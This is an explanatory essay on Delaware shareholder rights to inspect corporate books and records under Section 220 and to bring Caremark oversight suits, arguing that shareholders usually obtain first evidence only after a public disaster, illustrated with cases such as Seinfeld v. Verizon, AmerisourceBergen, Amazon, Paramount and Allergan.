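# Why shareholder information rights usually require a prior corporate disaster

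## What shareholders may inspect and what they may sue over

In American corporate law, shareholders have a limited right to inspect their company's internal records and an even more limited right to sue its directors on the company's behalf. Both rights come from state law, most importantly that of Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated even if their headquarters are elsewhere. Shareholders tend to use the two rights together, usually after a serious public failure such as a fatal accident or a large fine. By then the records can help establish who was to blame, but they come too late to prevent the harm. Whether shareholders could learn of a danger in time, at a chemical plant or a developer of advanced AI, depends partly on how much of this delay the law itself requires.

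### Who sees the records

A shareholder owns part of a company but does not help run it. *An Overview of the Stockholder's Statutory Right to Corporate Books and Records* (McIntyre, 2007) explains that shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints officers to manage the business day to day. Staff report safety tests and incidents to the officers, who pass the reports to the board if they think them important enough. Shareholders normally don't see these reports. They get the annual accounts, the papers for their own meetings and whatever else the company publishes.

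Directors can inspect company records much more easily than shareholders can. Under the Delaware Code, a director may examine the company's books and records, and "other corporate records", for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company objects, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder who wants to read the board's minutes has to prove that the purpose is proper.

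Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives shareholders the right to inspect corporate records. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, traces the reasoning to self-protection, since directors and officers are the shareholders' agents and people are entitled to know how their agents are conducting their affairs. Any shareholder can use the right, however small the holding. Before going to court for the records, the shareholder must make an inspection demand, which is a written request under oath. The demand must be in good faith and for a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. Valuing shares and investigating wrongdoing are both proper purposes, but a shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing will also need to show a court some evidence that it may have occurred. The demand must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable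 particularity, and the records must relate specifically to the purpose.

Since March 2025 the statute has also contained a closed list of what counts as "books and records". The main items are:

- the company's charter and bylaws;
- minutes of shareholders' meetings, general communications to shareholders and annual financial statements, each for the past three years;
- minutes of the board and its committees;
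- materials given to the board or a committee in connection with actions it took;
- the questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence.

This list does not include an engineer's warning that went no higher than a vice-president. Read literally, it also excludes a paper that the board received and did nothing about, although a court might well read the words more generously. According to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025), the older, looser rules still govern any demand that a shareholder made on or before February 17, 2025.

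Shareholders can obtain records outside the list in two ways. If a company never kept proper minutes or accounts, the court can order it to hand over whatever served the same function. For anything else, including emails, the shareholder must show a compelling need for the records and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the inspection cannot serve its purpose without those particular documents. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, by Holmes, Crough and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises companies on resisting such demands, notes that a shareholder previously had to show only a need, and only on the balance of probabilities.

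*City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the Delaware Court of Chancery, gives some idea of how much the change matters. Shareholders of Dayforce, a payroll-software company, suspected that its chief executive had talked to the private equity buyer about keeping his job before the merger agreement was signed. The company had told shareholders that no executive had done so. The magistrate, a junior judge of Delaware's specialist business court, agreed that the suspicion justified an inspection but refused to order the company to produce informal messages between directors and officers on the point. She reasoned that the formal board papers might not show when the chief executive had agreed to stay, but that the shareholders had not proved the messages were essential for finding out. Shareholders sometimes get more. In December 2025 the Delaware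 courts awarded a shareholder of a company called Unation nearly everything he had asked for, including some records outside the list, though the company had defaulted in that case.

### Who decides whether the company sues

If the records show that directors harmed the company, the claim against them belongs to the company. Under Delaware law the board manages the company's affairs, including its lawsuits, so the directors would be left to decide whether to sue themselves. The derivative suit addresses this problem by letting a shareholder sue on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company.

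Courts treat the derivative suit as an intrusion on the board's authority and restrict it closely. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court states that a shareholder may proceed only if the board has wrongly refused the shareholder's request to sue, or if asking would be pointless because the directors could not decide impartially. (Lawyers also call this request a "demand", but it is separate from an inspection demand.) Shareholders who bring oversight suits usually argue that asking would be pointless, most often because the directors face a substantial likelihood of having to pay damages themselves.

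A shareholder must show more than that one or two directors are compromised. *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test* (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, 2021) describes a suit over Facebook's costs from a proposed change to its share structure. The suit failed because the shareholder had not shown that at least half of the board was unable to judge the matter independently.

The business judgment rule also gives directors wide protection for their decisions, because courts review how directors reached a decision and not its merits. The Delaware Court of Chancery said in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors are not liable for a decision a judge thinks stupid, or even egregious, if they followed a rational process or were trying in good faith to serve the company. The court thought judges and juries were poorly equipped to second-guess boards,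 and said shareholders who want better judgment should elect better directors. So if a board heard about a danger, debated it and decided to carry on, shareholders probably have nothing to sue over unless carrying on meant breaking the law.

### The two forms of oversight claim

The remaining lawsuits concern dangers that a board never discussed, or heard about and ignored. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to catch wrongdoing by employees. The 1996 Caremark case narrowed that holding. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid doctors who referred patients to it. It pleaded guilty to a felony, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known. The court held that directors must at least try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting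 system that can bring them timely information. It then called the shareholders' argument "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, found the case against Caremark's directors extremely weak, and approved a settlement that consisted mostly of promises to supervise better.

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Stone v. Ritter* and stated it in two forms. A shareholder with an oversight claim, or Caremark claim, must show one of the following:

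- the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to them; or
- the directors set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it, which cut them off from the risks and problems they needed to hear about.

A case over Teligent, a drug company, illustrates a missing reporting system. Teligent could sell nothing without Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, yet the Delaware courts found no mention of FDA rules in the minutes of 30 committee meetings held between 2017 and 2021. Where a reporting system does exist, the dispute is usually about red flags, which are warnings that reached the people in charge and were clear enough that ignoring them suggests a conscious disregard of duty. McDonald's shareholders accused an executive of ignoring red flags about sexual harassment at the company, and the Delaware courts used the case to confirm that officers, like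 directors, owe a duty of oversight.

Both forms of oversight suit require bad faith, which means the directors must have known that they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. This is partly because Delaware allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. An oversight suit also requires a legal wrong and a loss.

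*Stone v. Ritter* shows how hard these suits are to win. AmSouth, a bank in Alabama, had failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a fraud, and paid $50 million in fines and penalties, allegedly the largest sum ever of its kind. The lower court accepted that the bank's controls were inadequate and that information had not been reaching the board, but the shareholders still lost. A consultant's report described a compliance department of nineteen people, written policies that the board had approved, and a responsible officer who briefed the board every year. The Delaware Supreme Court concluded that the shareholders were treating a bad outcome as bad faith.

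### Why courts want shareholders to inspect first

Outsiders have difficulty showing what directors knew. In most American litigation, the parties find this out through discovery, which lets each side compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. But discovery ordinarily opens only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, in which the defendants ask the judge to end the case based on the complaint alone. Derivative complaints must meet a stricter standard than most. Under Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery, a shareholder who has not asked the board to sue must give specific facts showing why not. For an oversight claim, the shareholder therefore needs specific facts about what the directors knew and failed to do before being able to use discovery to find them.

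*A New Caremark Era* (Shapira, 2021) explains why courts screen shareholder suits so early. The company bears almost all the cost of discovery, so a lawyer with a weak case could use the threat of that cost to extract a quick settlement that benefits only the lawyer. Early screening prevents this, but it also throws out some good cases, in which the harm can run to billions of dollars. In response, Delaware's courts have for years told shareholders to use the "tools at hand", including inspection demands under Section 220, before they file (Min and Krischik, 2022, *Realigning Stockholder Inspection Rights*).

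Two lawsuits over the same accounting failures at a car-parts company suggest that shareholders do better to inspect documents before suing. One shareholder sued in a New York federal court three days after the company announced the irregularities, and the court soon dismissed the suit. Another served an inspection demand in May 2017, fought the company over documents for more than a year, and filed a 116-page complaint in Delaware in February 2019. The Delaware court let that complaint proceed. Shapira attributes much of the difference to the inspection, and he is probably right, though different courts decided the cases.

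Shareholders who sue without first inspecting records also risk annoying the judge. After three safety incidents in 2011 at Hecla, a mining company, some shareholders rushed to court without asking for records. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit and held that they had not adequately represented Hecla's interests, which left other shareholders free to sue again, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Hastily Filed Caremark Action* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). The article warned companies to expect more inspection demands after any "corporate trauma", the courts' term for the damaging event that typically precedes an oversight suit.

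Inspection can also defeat a suit. The AmSouth shareholders had used Section 220 to obtain company papers, including a compliance policy that the board had adopted four months before the bank learned it was under investigation. The Supreme Court cited the policy against them. Since the 2025 amendments, a company may make it a condition of inspection that everything it produces will count as part of any later complaint, which stops a shareholder from quoting only the damaging pages.

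### The sequence

Put in order, the process has seven steps.

1. **First evidence.** The shareholder comes across something that suggests wrongdoing. This has to come first: according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220 Books* (2026), a court will generally consider only the evidence that the shareholder cited in the demand or had available when making it. (The ruling that the firm describes upheld an exception, by three votes to two.)
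2. **Inspection demand.** The shareholder sends the written demand under oath. Formal slips can be fatal. A shareholder who fails to verify the final version of the demand, or who goes to court before the waiting period is over, can lose the inspection altogether, as McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* reports.
3. **Refusal or production.** If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder may go to the Court of Chancery. Many companies hand over some records and withhold others. Dayforce, the payroll company, produced 54 documents over about ten weeks and then declared its production complete.
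4. **Possible trial over inspection.** This is a small trial about documents, and nobody's liability is at stake in it. The Dayforce shareholders sued in January 2026, had half a day in court in June and got their ruling in August, ten months after the first demand.
5. **Complaint.** The shareholder drafts a derivative complaint from the records and from public sources, and explains in it why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue.
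6. **Motion to dismiss.** The directors ask the judge to end the case there. Until a run of successes that began in 2019, oversight claims routinely ended at this step.
7. **Discovery.** The shareholder can now compel the company to produce emails without the special proof that Section 220 requires for them, and can question directors under oath. A settlement or a full trial follows.

None of these steps explicitly requires a disaster. The Dayforce shareholders won a partial inspection over a merger in which nobody was hurt and investors received $70 a share. But the Caremark suit was filed one day after an indictment, the AmSouth suit followed a record fine, and the Hecla suit followed a run of accidents at a mine. Which of the seven steps legally require a disaster, and which can shareholders satisfy without one, even though they usually rely on one?

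## How much a shareholder must already know

Shareholders who want to act early tend to get stuck at the first step, which is finding evidence. Delaware judges require a "credible basis", meaning some evidence from which a court can infer possible wrongdoing or mismanagement. The leading rulings on this test do not require proof that anyone has suffered harm, but a shareholder worried about a danger may have evidence only of the danger, not of wrongdoing.

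### A failed bank merger

The standard account of the test comes from a dispute over a bank merger. In September 1994, Security First, the parent of an Ohio savings bank, agreed to merge with Mid Am, a much larger banking group, in a deal worth about $79 million. Security First's share price rose. The deal collapsed in December. Security First said that Mid Am's management philosophy had turned out to be fundamentally different from its own, and paid Mid Am $275,000 to end the agreement. The share price dropped. U.S. Die Casting, which owned about 5% of Security First's shares, asked to see the company's records, and Security First refused.

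U.S. Die Casting based its case on facts that were hard to explain. The merger agreement capped Mid Am's expenses at $250,000 and made them payable only after certain events, which had not happened. Security First had paid $25,000 more than the cap without asking Mid Am to document its costs. It had also agreed to owe a $2 million fee if another buyer took it over within eighteen months, instead of twelve. U.S. Die Casting's owner also pointed out at trial that any difference in philosophy must have existed before Security First and Mid Am signed the agreement.

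In *Security First Corporation v. U.S. Die Casting and Development Company* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder can justify an inspection by persuading the court, on the balance of probabilities, that there is a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. That is much easier than showing that wrongdoing probably took place. A judge who thinks the directors most likely behaved properly can still order an inspection if the reasons for doubt are real. The evidence can come from "documents, logic, testimony or otherwise". The judges wrote of "probable" wrongdoing in some passages and "possible" mismanagement in others, but later rulings have settled on "possible".

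The trial judge granted U.S. Die Casting every record it requested, including the minutes of every board meeting since January 1994, although talks with Mid Am had started only that spring. The Delaware Supreme Court sent the order back because a shareholder must show that each category of records is essential to the investigation.

### Seinfeld's objection

Frank Seinfeld owned about 3,884 shares in Verizon, the telephone company. He asked for its records of what it paid its three most senior executives from 2000 to 2002. He calculated that they had received $205 million in total, which he thought excessive and wasteful. He claimed that all three were doing the same job and had received more than their contracts allowed. According to Morris James' *Books-and-Records Action Dismissed Where No Credible Evidence to Justify Investigation*, he also alleged that Verizon had changed its long-term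 bonus plan soon after signing at least two of the contracts, which raised the executives' pay again.

Seinfeld undermined his case when he admitted under oath, in questioning by Verizon's lawyers, that he had no factual support for his claim of mismanagement. He conceded that the three executives did not duplicate one another's work, and that he had no factual basis for saying they had not earned their contractual pay. He also accepted that the $205 million figure might be wrong. The Court of Chancery concluded that he was acting on suspicion or curiosity, and that disagreeing with a board about pay is not evidence of wrongdoing.

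Seinfeld then appealed, and his argument was stronger than his facts. The Delaware courts had been telling shareholders to inspect records before suing, but would not allow an inspection without evidence. He said a shareholder who already had evidence would simply sue. Everyone else would have only suspicions, "unless there is a whistle blower, or a video cassette", because the company held the records that could confirm them. He called the inspection right a mirage and asked the court to let shareholders of public companies make a limited inspection based on reasonable beliefs and logic drawn from public disclosures.

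The judges asked both sides for further written argument on whether a shareholder with a merely rational basis for concern should be able to see "carefully limited categories" of records, and whether any other lower standard would work. They ultimately kept the existing test. Justice Holland (2006) wrote for a unanimous court in *Seinfeld v. Verizon Communications, Inc* that inspections cost the company money, and that shareholders would not want it to keep producing information once the cost exceeds the value. He reasoned that investigating a credible allegation benefits the company, but an "indiscriminate fishing expedition" does not. He described the credible-basis test as the lowest possible burden of proof, since anything lower would require no evidence at all. He also noted that the test had not stopped shareholders in practice. Verizon had counted only two cases, including Seinfeld's,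 in which a court found no credible basis for a demand to investigate wrongdoing.

### Is the court's reply a good one?

The argument from cost is right in general but fits Seinfeld's request badly. He asked about the pay of three people over three years, and a company can copy an employment contract for almost nothing. But without some threshold, a large company could face a stream of requests from shareholders with tiny stakes, on any subject that worried them. All the shareholders would bear the costs, though most had asked for nothing.

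The threshold also costs shareholders money. A lawyer's note on the ruling, *Section 220 demand requires credible basis of wrongdoing* (2006), called the case a "long and expensive fruitless fight" for Seinfeld. Someone with a few thousand shares has little reason to pay for one, since any benefit from exposing waste is shared among all the shareholders.

The claim that no lower burden is possible seems weaker. The judges had described an intermediate option, in which a shareholder with less evidence would see fewer records. Holland did not explain why strict limits on the records would not have controlled the cost. He treated anything below the existing test as inspection on "mere suspicion", which the courts had rejected many times.

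Verizon's count of failed demands doesn't settle much either, because it covers only people who went to court. A lawyer will usually tell a shareholder with no evidence not to bother, so the people Seinfeld was worried about would hardly appear in the count. The opinion's list of about fifteen successful demands is more useful because it mentions some of the evidence. In one case the company had restated its accounts and federal authorities had begun criminal proceedings, and in another the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, had already identified misconduct. But not all the successful shareholders had waited for a scandal. Some succeeded with inconsistent press releases, suspicious expense figures or the testimony of an expert.

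Seinfeld also overstated the problem. Evidence that justifies an inspection is usually far too weak for a derivative complaint, so the inspection right is useful to a shareholder who has enough evidence for the first but not the second. U.S. Die Casting was in that position when it won with little more than awkward questions about a payment. Seinfeld might have done better if he had pressed the timing of the bonus change and not conceded the rest.

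The objection is therefore only partly right, but it is strongest in the cases that matter most for safety. A suspicious payment or merger tends to leave public traces, because companies must disclose such things and investors read the disclosures. An engineer's warning that managers have suppressed may leave none, and then even a clever shareholder has no evidence to reason from.

### A wrong that need not win in court

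In May 2019 two pension and benefit funds that held shares in AmerisourceBergen, one of the largest American distributors of opioid painkillers, asked for board papers going back to 2010. Shareholders already had plenty of evidence of possible wrongdoing. Federal rules require distributors to watch for suspicious orders, and in 2007 the Drug Enforcement Administration had suspended the licence of the company's Orlando distribution centre for failing to do so. Two congressional investigations later found similar failings, and the attorneys general of forty-one states had sued the company or demanded its documents. The company had spent more than $1 billion on opioid lawsuits and investigations.

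AmerisourceBergen argued that the funds had to show wrongdoing over which they could win a lawsuit. It said they couldn't, because its charter protected directors from paying damages for carelessness and the funds had waited too long to sue. It also complained that the funds had not said exactly what they would do with the records.

Justice Traynor (2020), in *AmerisourceBergen Corporation v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund*, rejected both arguments. A shareholder has to show possible wrongdoing, but need not show that a lawsuit over it would succeed or say in advance how the records will be used. Shareholders who find mismanagement can sue, but they can also ask the board for reforms, propose a resolution at the next annual meeting or campaign to replace the directors, none of which depends on whether a court would award damages.

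Under a narrow exception, the court can refuse an inspection if the shareholder's only aim is to sue and an undisputed procedural obstacle makes the suit hopeless. Delaware judges have refused when the shareholder had no standing to sue or had plainly missed the deadline for suing. A careful lawyer can usually avoid the exception by mentioning other uses for the records in the demand, as the funds' lawyers had done.

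The ruling makes the inspection right considerably wider than the right to sue. A board that was merely careless about a danger may still have mismanaged the company, and shareholders with some evidence of that can ask to see the records even if they could never win damages.

### Government lawsuits as evidence

A lawsuit or investigation by a public authority is an obvious thing to cite in an inspection demand, but it does not prove the alleged wrongdoing. Amazon and a family trust that owned some of its shares disputed how much such an accusation should count.

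In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal competition regulator, joined seventeen states in suing Amazon. Their complaint alleged twenty counts of illegal conduct, including abuse of Amazon's power over independent sellers on its website. The following month the trust served its inspection demand, which cited the FTC suit, a similar suit by California, a settlement with Washington state and a fine of €1.13 billion in Italy, among other things. Amazon offered some documents if the trust agreed to use them only in Delaware litigation. The trust refused and went to court.

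The Amazon shareholder lost twice. The magistrate reasoned that the FTC's complaint contained allegations, not evidence. She also relied on a 2022 ruling against other Amazon shareholders, in which the judge had looked for a "plus factor", something beyond investigations and lawsuits. A more senior judge then rejected the demand without considering the evidence, because he thought its stated purpose was "astoundingly broad".

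The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in July 2025. In *Roberta Ann K.W. Wong Leung Revocable Trust v. Amazon.com*, Justice Griffiths (2025) held that the judge should have looked at the evidence, and that shareholders who rely on government proceedings face the same burden as everyone else, with no separate plus factor. In practice they will often need more than an untested allegation, but they do not need to wait until the government wins. A federal judge had by then allowed most of the FTC's claims to proceed. Griffiths thought that this ruling, the California suit, the Washington settlement and the Italian fine were enough together, though each might have been too little alone. He gave almost no weight to a European Commission investigation that had ended with Amazon promising to change some practices.

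He left open whether the trust would have won without the federal judge's decision. The answer could matter a great deal to a shareholder who needs records quickly. The FTC had investigated for four years before suing, and another year passed before its claims survived Amazon's motion to dismiss. The trust's case took twenty-one months from demand to ruling.

The case also shows how a shareholder can get around the circular requirement in Seinfeld by relying on a regulator's investigation. Amazon had given the FTC and the states about 1.7 million documents during their investigation. The trust could not have obtained these documents, but it could rely on a lawsuit brought by officials who had read them. This helps only if a regulator has the power to investigate the problem and uses it.

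### Leaks, and events after the demand

Shareholders can also rely on journalists' reporting. Shari Redstone controlled Paramount, the film and television company, through National Amusements, which held most of the voting shares. In 2023 she began considering a sale of National Amusements. Newspapers, citing unnamed people close to the talks, reported that she had rejected an $11 billion offer for Paramount's film studio in favour of a deal with Skydance, another media company. *Variety*, a trade magazine, reported that a committee of Paramount's board had refused to consider a $27 billion offer for the whole company. Rhode Island's public pension fund, which owned non-voting shares, suspected that Redstone was steering buyers towards her own stake at the other shareholders' expense. It served an inspection demand on April 5, 2024.

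Paramount replied that nobody could have diverted an opportunity, because it had not agreed to any sale. Over the next few weeks, Paramount confirmed that four directors were leaving and removed its chief executive, who had reportedly clashed with Redstone. In July it announced a merger with Skydance. The magistrate refused to consider evidence from after the demand and found the earlier evidence too weak. On review, a more senior judge also considered the later evidence and ruled for the fund.

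Paramount appealed on both the anonymous sources and the later evidence. All five justices sided with the fund on the anonymous sources, although Gibson Dunn gives the vote on the whole decision as 3–2. Justice Traynor (2026), in *Paramount Global v. State of Rhode Island Office of the General Treasurer*, wrote that judges must decide case by case whether anonymously sourced reports are reliable, and that he would be uneasy with a rule that a newspaper's good reputation is enough. The judge below had also considered that there were 47 articles, many of them detailed, that Paramount's public filings had confirmed some of what they reported, and that Paramount had relied on similar articles itself.

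This partly answers Seinfeld, who thought a shareholder would need a whistleblower. An unnamed whistleblower who talks to a reputable newspaper may now be enough, at least if other evidence supports the story.

The justices split over the later evidence. The majority kept the general rule against considering it, but held that a judge may do so in exceptional circumstances if the evidence is material and does not unfairly prejudice the company. Paramount had little basis for claiming unfair surprise, since the evidence concerned its own conduct, and the company had not objected before trial and had offered later evidence of its own. Traynor found nothing in the statute that forbade the exception. Without it, he said, a shareholder would have to serve a new demand and perhaps file a new lawsuit whenever important information emerged.

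Chief Justice Seitz and Justice Valihura would have excluded all later evidence. They feared that shareholders would rush to court with weak demands and hope that evidence emerged later. They also thought the exception would undercut the waiting period before anyone can sue and add arguments about what counts as "material" to a proceeding that is supposed to be quick. They cited the Paramount dispute itself, where the fund had served a second demand in October 2024, after the merger announcement, and Paramount had cooperated with it. They therefore considered the fight over the first demand a waste of time.

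The dissenters may well be right about that dispute. The Skydance deal closed in August 2025, more than seven months before the Supreme Court ruled. Gibson Dunn expects the decision to lead some shareholders to file early, and expects more litigation over what counts as exceptional. But the general rule probably matters more than the exception to a shareholder with an early worry about safety. If a demand rests on thin evidence and the feared accident then happens, the shareholder may have to start again with a new demand.

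### Evidence of danger and evidence of wrongdoing

The test does not require harm in any of these cases. The Rhode Island fund made its demand before Paramount had agreed to any deal, and the judges who ruled for it did not require proof that shareholders had lost money. A large loss does not by itself entitle a shareholder to an inspection either. Seinfeld complained that $205 million had left the company, but he was denied an inspection because he could not show anything improper about it.

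Still, harm to the company helps in practice. Griffiths wrote that lawsuits and investigations that have moved beyond untested allegations can be sufficient, "especially when liability or fines could result in a corporate trauma". He also quoted the Court of Chancery's conclusion about AmerisourceBergen, that a shareholder has a proper purpose where the company has suffered a significant trauma and there is a credible basis to suspect that it broke the law. The court did not say that this was the only way to satisfy the test. But a judge weighing limited evidence will find it easier to suspect wrongdoing at a company that has just paid a billion-dollar settlement.

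The more serious difficulty in preventing an accident is that a danger can exist without wrongdoing. A shareholder in a chemical company might obtain an independent engineer's report that gives an ageing storage tank a one-in-ten chance of rupturing within five years and killing people nearby. That would be excellent evidence of danger. But the tank might meet every legal standard, and the directors might have read a similar report, discussed it and decided to replace the tank in three years. The shareholder may think this reckless, but a Delaware judge could treat the complaint as disagreement with a business decision, which does not justify an inspection.

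Suppose instead that the tank is in good condition, but the shareholder has a letter showing that the company certified to a regulator that it had carried out inspections when it had not. The letter is plainly evidence of wrongdoing and should be enough, even though there may be no danger to anyone. An engineer's report can also become evidence of wrongdoing, but only alongside something else, such as signs that the company was breaking a safety law, lying to investors about the tank or hiding the problem from its board.

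Shareholders sometimes try to argue from the size of the risk alone. AbbVie, a drug company, agreed to a merger partly for its tax advantages, lost them when the Treasury changed its interpretation of the law, and paid a $1.635 billion fee to get out of the deal. Even though the company had already lost the money, its shareholders still had to accuse the directors of wrongdoing, so they argued that the risk had been so large and obvious that the directors must have breached their duties by signing. AmerisourceBergen later cited the case to support its own refusal to open its records.

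It is not entirely clear how much "mismanagement" covers. Since Traynor held in 2020 that the suspected wrong need not be one a shareholder could win a lawsuit over, a shareholder might argue that running an extreme risk is mismanagement even when it is legal. The argument seems respectable, especially if there are signs the board never properly considered the danger. But Security First and Paramount were about suspicious deals, Seinfeld's case was about pay, and AmerisourceBergen and Amazon were already facing government lawsuits. In these cases, no court opened a company's records because of a danger alone.

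### Purposes that need no suspicion

Shareholders could try to avoid the problem by asking for records for a purpose that doesn't require accusing anyone of wrongdoing, such as valuing their shares. Traynor listed this among many purposes that Delaware courts have accepted, along with evaluating an offer to buy the shares and contacting other shareholders.

A shareholder who requests records to value shares can get only the records needed for that purpose. Those include accounts, forecasts and perhaps the terms on which other investors bought in, but it is harder to explain why a valuation requires safety test results. A shareholder could correctly argue that a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, but nearly everything a company does affects the value of its shares to some extent. A judge who accepted this argument alone would be allowing the general search that the credible-basis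 test exists to prevent. The shareholder would probably need to point to a particular safety problem that could change the price, and so would already need to know something about it. At a listed company, the market price and published financial information also make it difficult to show a need for more. A valuation request is likely to be more useful at a private company, though mainly for learning about its finances.

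A list of the other shareholders is easier still to get, because the company has to prove that the purpose of the request is improper. But the list contains names and holdings, with no information about safety. Even this request can fail. U.S. Die Casting asked for Security First's shareholder list to write to the other shareholders about the merger, but its owner then admitted under oath that he had no idea what he would do with the list. The Delaware Supreme Court attributed the request to idle curiosity and refused it.

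## Where the first evidence comes from

A shareholder can meet the credible-basis test without pointing to any harm, but Delaware judges and lawyers tend to assume that the first evidence will come from a public disaster. This is mostly because outsiders rarely hear about a danger until something goes wrong, and lawyers have little reason to take a case until there is a loss to recover.

### Nine years of warnings at Allergan

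Allergan made Botox, which doctors use to treat muscle disorders as well as wrinkles. By 2004 the FDA had approved four medical uses. Doctors could legally prescribe it for other conditions, such as headaches, but Allergan could not legally market it for them. In *Louisiana Municipal Police Employees’ Retirement System v. Pyott*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, Laster (2012) describes what the directors knew, giving the shareholders the benefit of the doubt, as judges do early in a case.

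The FDA first wrote to Allergan about misleading promotion in August 2001. In October 2006 the company's general counsel emailed the directors about a doctor who had spoken at eight Allergan dinners in a year and shown slides about using Botox for headaches. The counsel thought the FDA was very likely to act. By 2007 unapproved uses made up 70–80% of nearly $600 million in annual medical sales.

Shareholders could see that Botox sales were growing and could read in the 2004 annual report that marketing the drug for unapproved uses was illegal, but neither fact was evidence that Allergan was marketing it that way. The general counsel's email was internal, and Laster lists the FDA's warning letters among the non-public records that a shareholder obtained only later, through an inspection.

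On September 1, 2010, Allergan agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay $600 million in criminal and civil fines, almost as much as its profit for the previous year. One pension fund sued two days later, and another served an inspection demand in November. If a sales manager had talked to a newspaper in 2006, a shareholder might have been able to ask for the same records four years earlier.

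Without such a leak, outsiders depend mainly on securities filings, public records and news reports (Borden, 2013, *Of Outside Monitors and Inside Monitors*). A company has to publish its revenue and major lawsuits, but it doesn't usually publish warnings its managers have chosen not to act on. If the employees who know about the problem keep quiet, a shareholder has no evidence of it to cite.

Lawyers who bring securities-fraud suits in the federal courts, where Section 220 is not available, often hire private investigators to find former employees who will talk. In a suit against Motorola, eight former employees explained how the company had concealed technical problems. But *Corporate Law, Retooled* (Shapira, 2021) describes this work as expensive and unreliable. Most informants want to stay anonymous, which makes some judges doubt them, and some take back their stories when the company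 finds out who they are.

Government investigators can gather evidence more easily because they can compel people to hand over documents and answer questions. The FBI and two other federal agencies investigated Allergan for three years. Prosecutors filed a sentencing memorandum and the plea agreement in early October 2010, and within a week the first pension fund had filed a longer complaint that, in Laster's word, "cribbed" from those filings. An agency can act before anyone has been hurt, but a warning letter only alleges a violation, while a guilty plea establishes one and usually comes with a detailed account of what the company did.

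### Who pays the lawyers

Someone also has to pay for the case. Laster explains that most investors hold small stakes in many companies and have no reason to watch any of them closely. Specialised law firms do this work instead, for contingent fees that they collect only if they win or settle.

These firms normally earn nothing from an inspection. Cox, Martin and Thomas (2020) report in *The Paradox of Delaware’s “Tools at Hand” Doctrine* that the firm absorbs the cost unless a later lawsuit succeeds, while the company's lawyers charge by the hour and lose nothing if the dispute drags on. The later lawsuit is also unlikely to succeed. Borden counted 248 oversight claims under Delaware law by 2013, of which only fourteen had survived a motion to dismiss.

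Suppose a law firm expects to spend $1 million on an inspection and the suit that follows. It thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning, and it would receive a fifth of whatever the company recovers. To break even, it needs a potential recovery of $25 million. A fine of several hundred million dollars easily justifies the risk, but a safety failure that could kill many people does not if it has so far cost the company nothing.

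Lawyers can sometimes earn a fee without winning money, for example by persuading a company to reform its compliance department. Lawyers earned a fee this way in the original Caremark case, but Shapira points out that the judge cut it because they had mostly followed the government's investigation and added little. Shareholders may also use inspected records to campaign for new directors or propose a resolution, but a campaign produces no fund from which to pay a lawyer.

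The fee system also encourages lawyers to sue as soon as a disaster becomes public, often without inspecting company records first. Many courts outside Delaware tend to give control of a case to whoever files first, or lawyers think they do. After the Allergan plea, several firms filed suits within a month. When the second pension fund asked to join the Delaware case so that it could use company records, the first fund called its efforts "indefensible". Laster thought the lawyers were behaving rationally, and proposed a presumption that a shareholder who rushes to court without investigating is not an adequate representative of the company. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed his decision the following year and did not adopt the presumption.

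Shareholders who inspect company records before suing can lose their case because others sued without doing so and lost. After *The New York Times* reported that Walmart's Mexican subsidiary had paid bribes and that executives had covered them up, one group of shareholders sued in Delaware, where the judge told them to inspect records first. Another group sued in Arkansas without an inspection and lost. In 2018 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the Arkansas loss also ended the Delaware suit. Cox and colleagues feared that the ruling would put lawyers at a disadvantage if they did what the courts had told them to do.

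A shareholder worried about a danger nobody else has noticed has no rivals, but will probably have to pay for the lawyer. A pension fund or a charity may be able to afford one. In an earlier study of cases from 1981 to 1994, Martin and Thomas put the cost of a dispute over books and records at under $50,000. The cost is probably much higher now, since shareholders' court filings had more than doubled in length by the later period and companies' had nearly tripled.

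### Events that have given shareholders a start

The table gives examples of the main triggers, the events or documents that supply a shareholder's first evidence. Some led to a ruling on inspection, and others are known mainly from the lawsuit that followed. "Serious harm" covers injury to people outside the company and large losses to the company.

| Trigger | Example | What happened in court | Before or after serious harm |
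|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or recall | Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream killed three people | Oversight suit went ahead | After |
| Prosecution or fine | Allergan, after its guilty plea | Judge delayed the main suit while a fund obtained records | After |
| Regulator's sanctions and lawsuits | AmerisourceBergen, over opioids | Inspection allowed | After |
| Regulator's lawsuit | Amazon, over its treatment of sellers | Evidence held sufficient for an inspection | After the alleged harm to sellers, before any finding against Amazon in that suit |
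| Press investigation | Walmart, over bribery in Mexico | Inspection case, then a failed derivative suit | After the alleged bribery |
| Press reports of private talks | Paramount, over a possible sale | Inspection allowed | Before any deal |
| Whistleblower's lawsuit | AmerisourceBergen, over repackaged cancer drugs | Oversight suit went ahead | After |
| Company's own announcement | Security First, over a payment after a failed merger | Inspection allowed, but court ordered the request narrowed | Small loss only |

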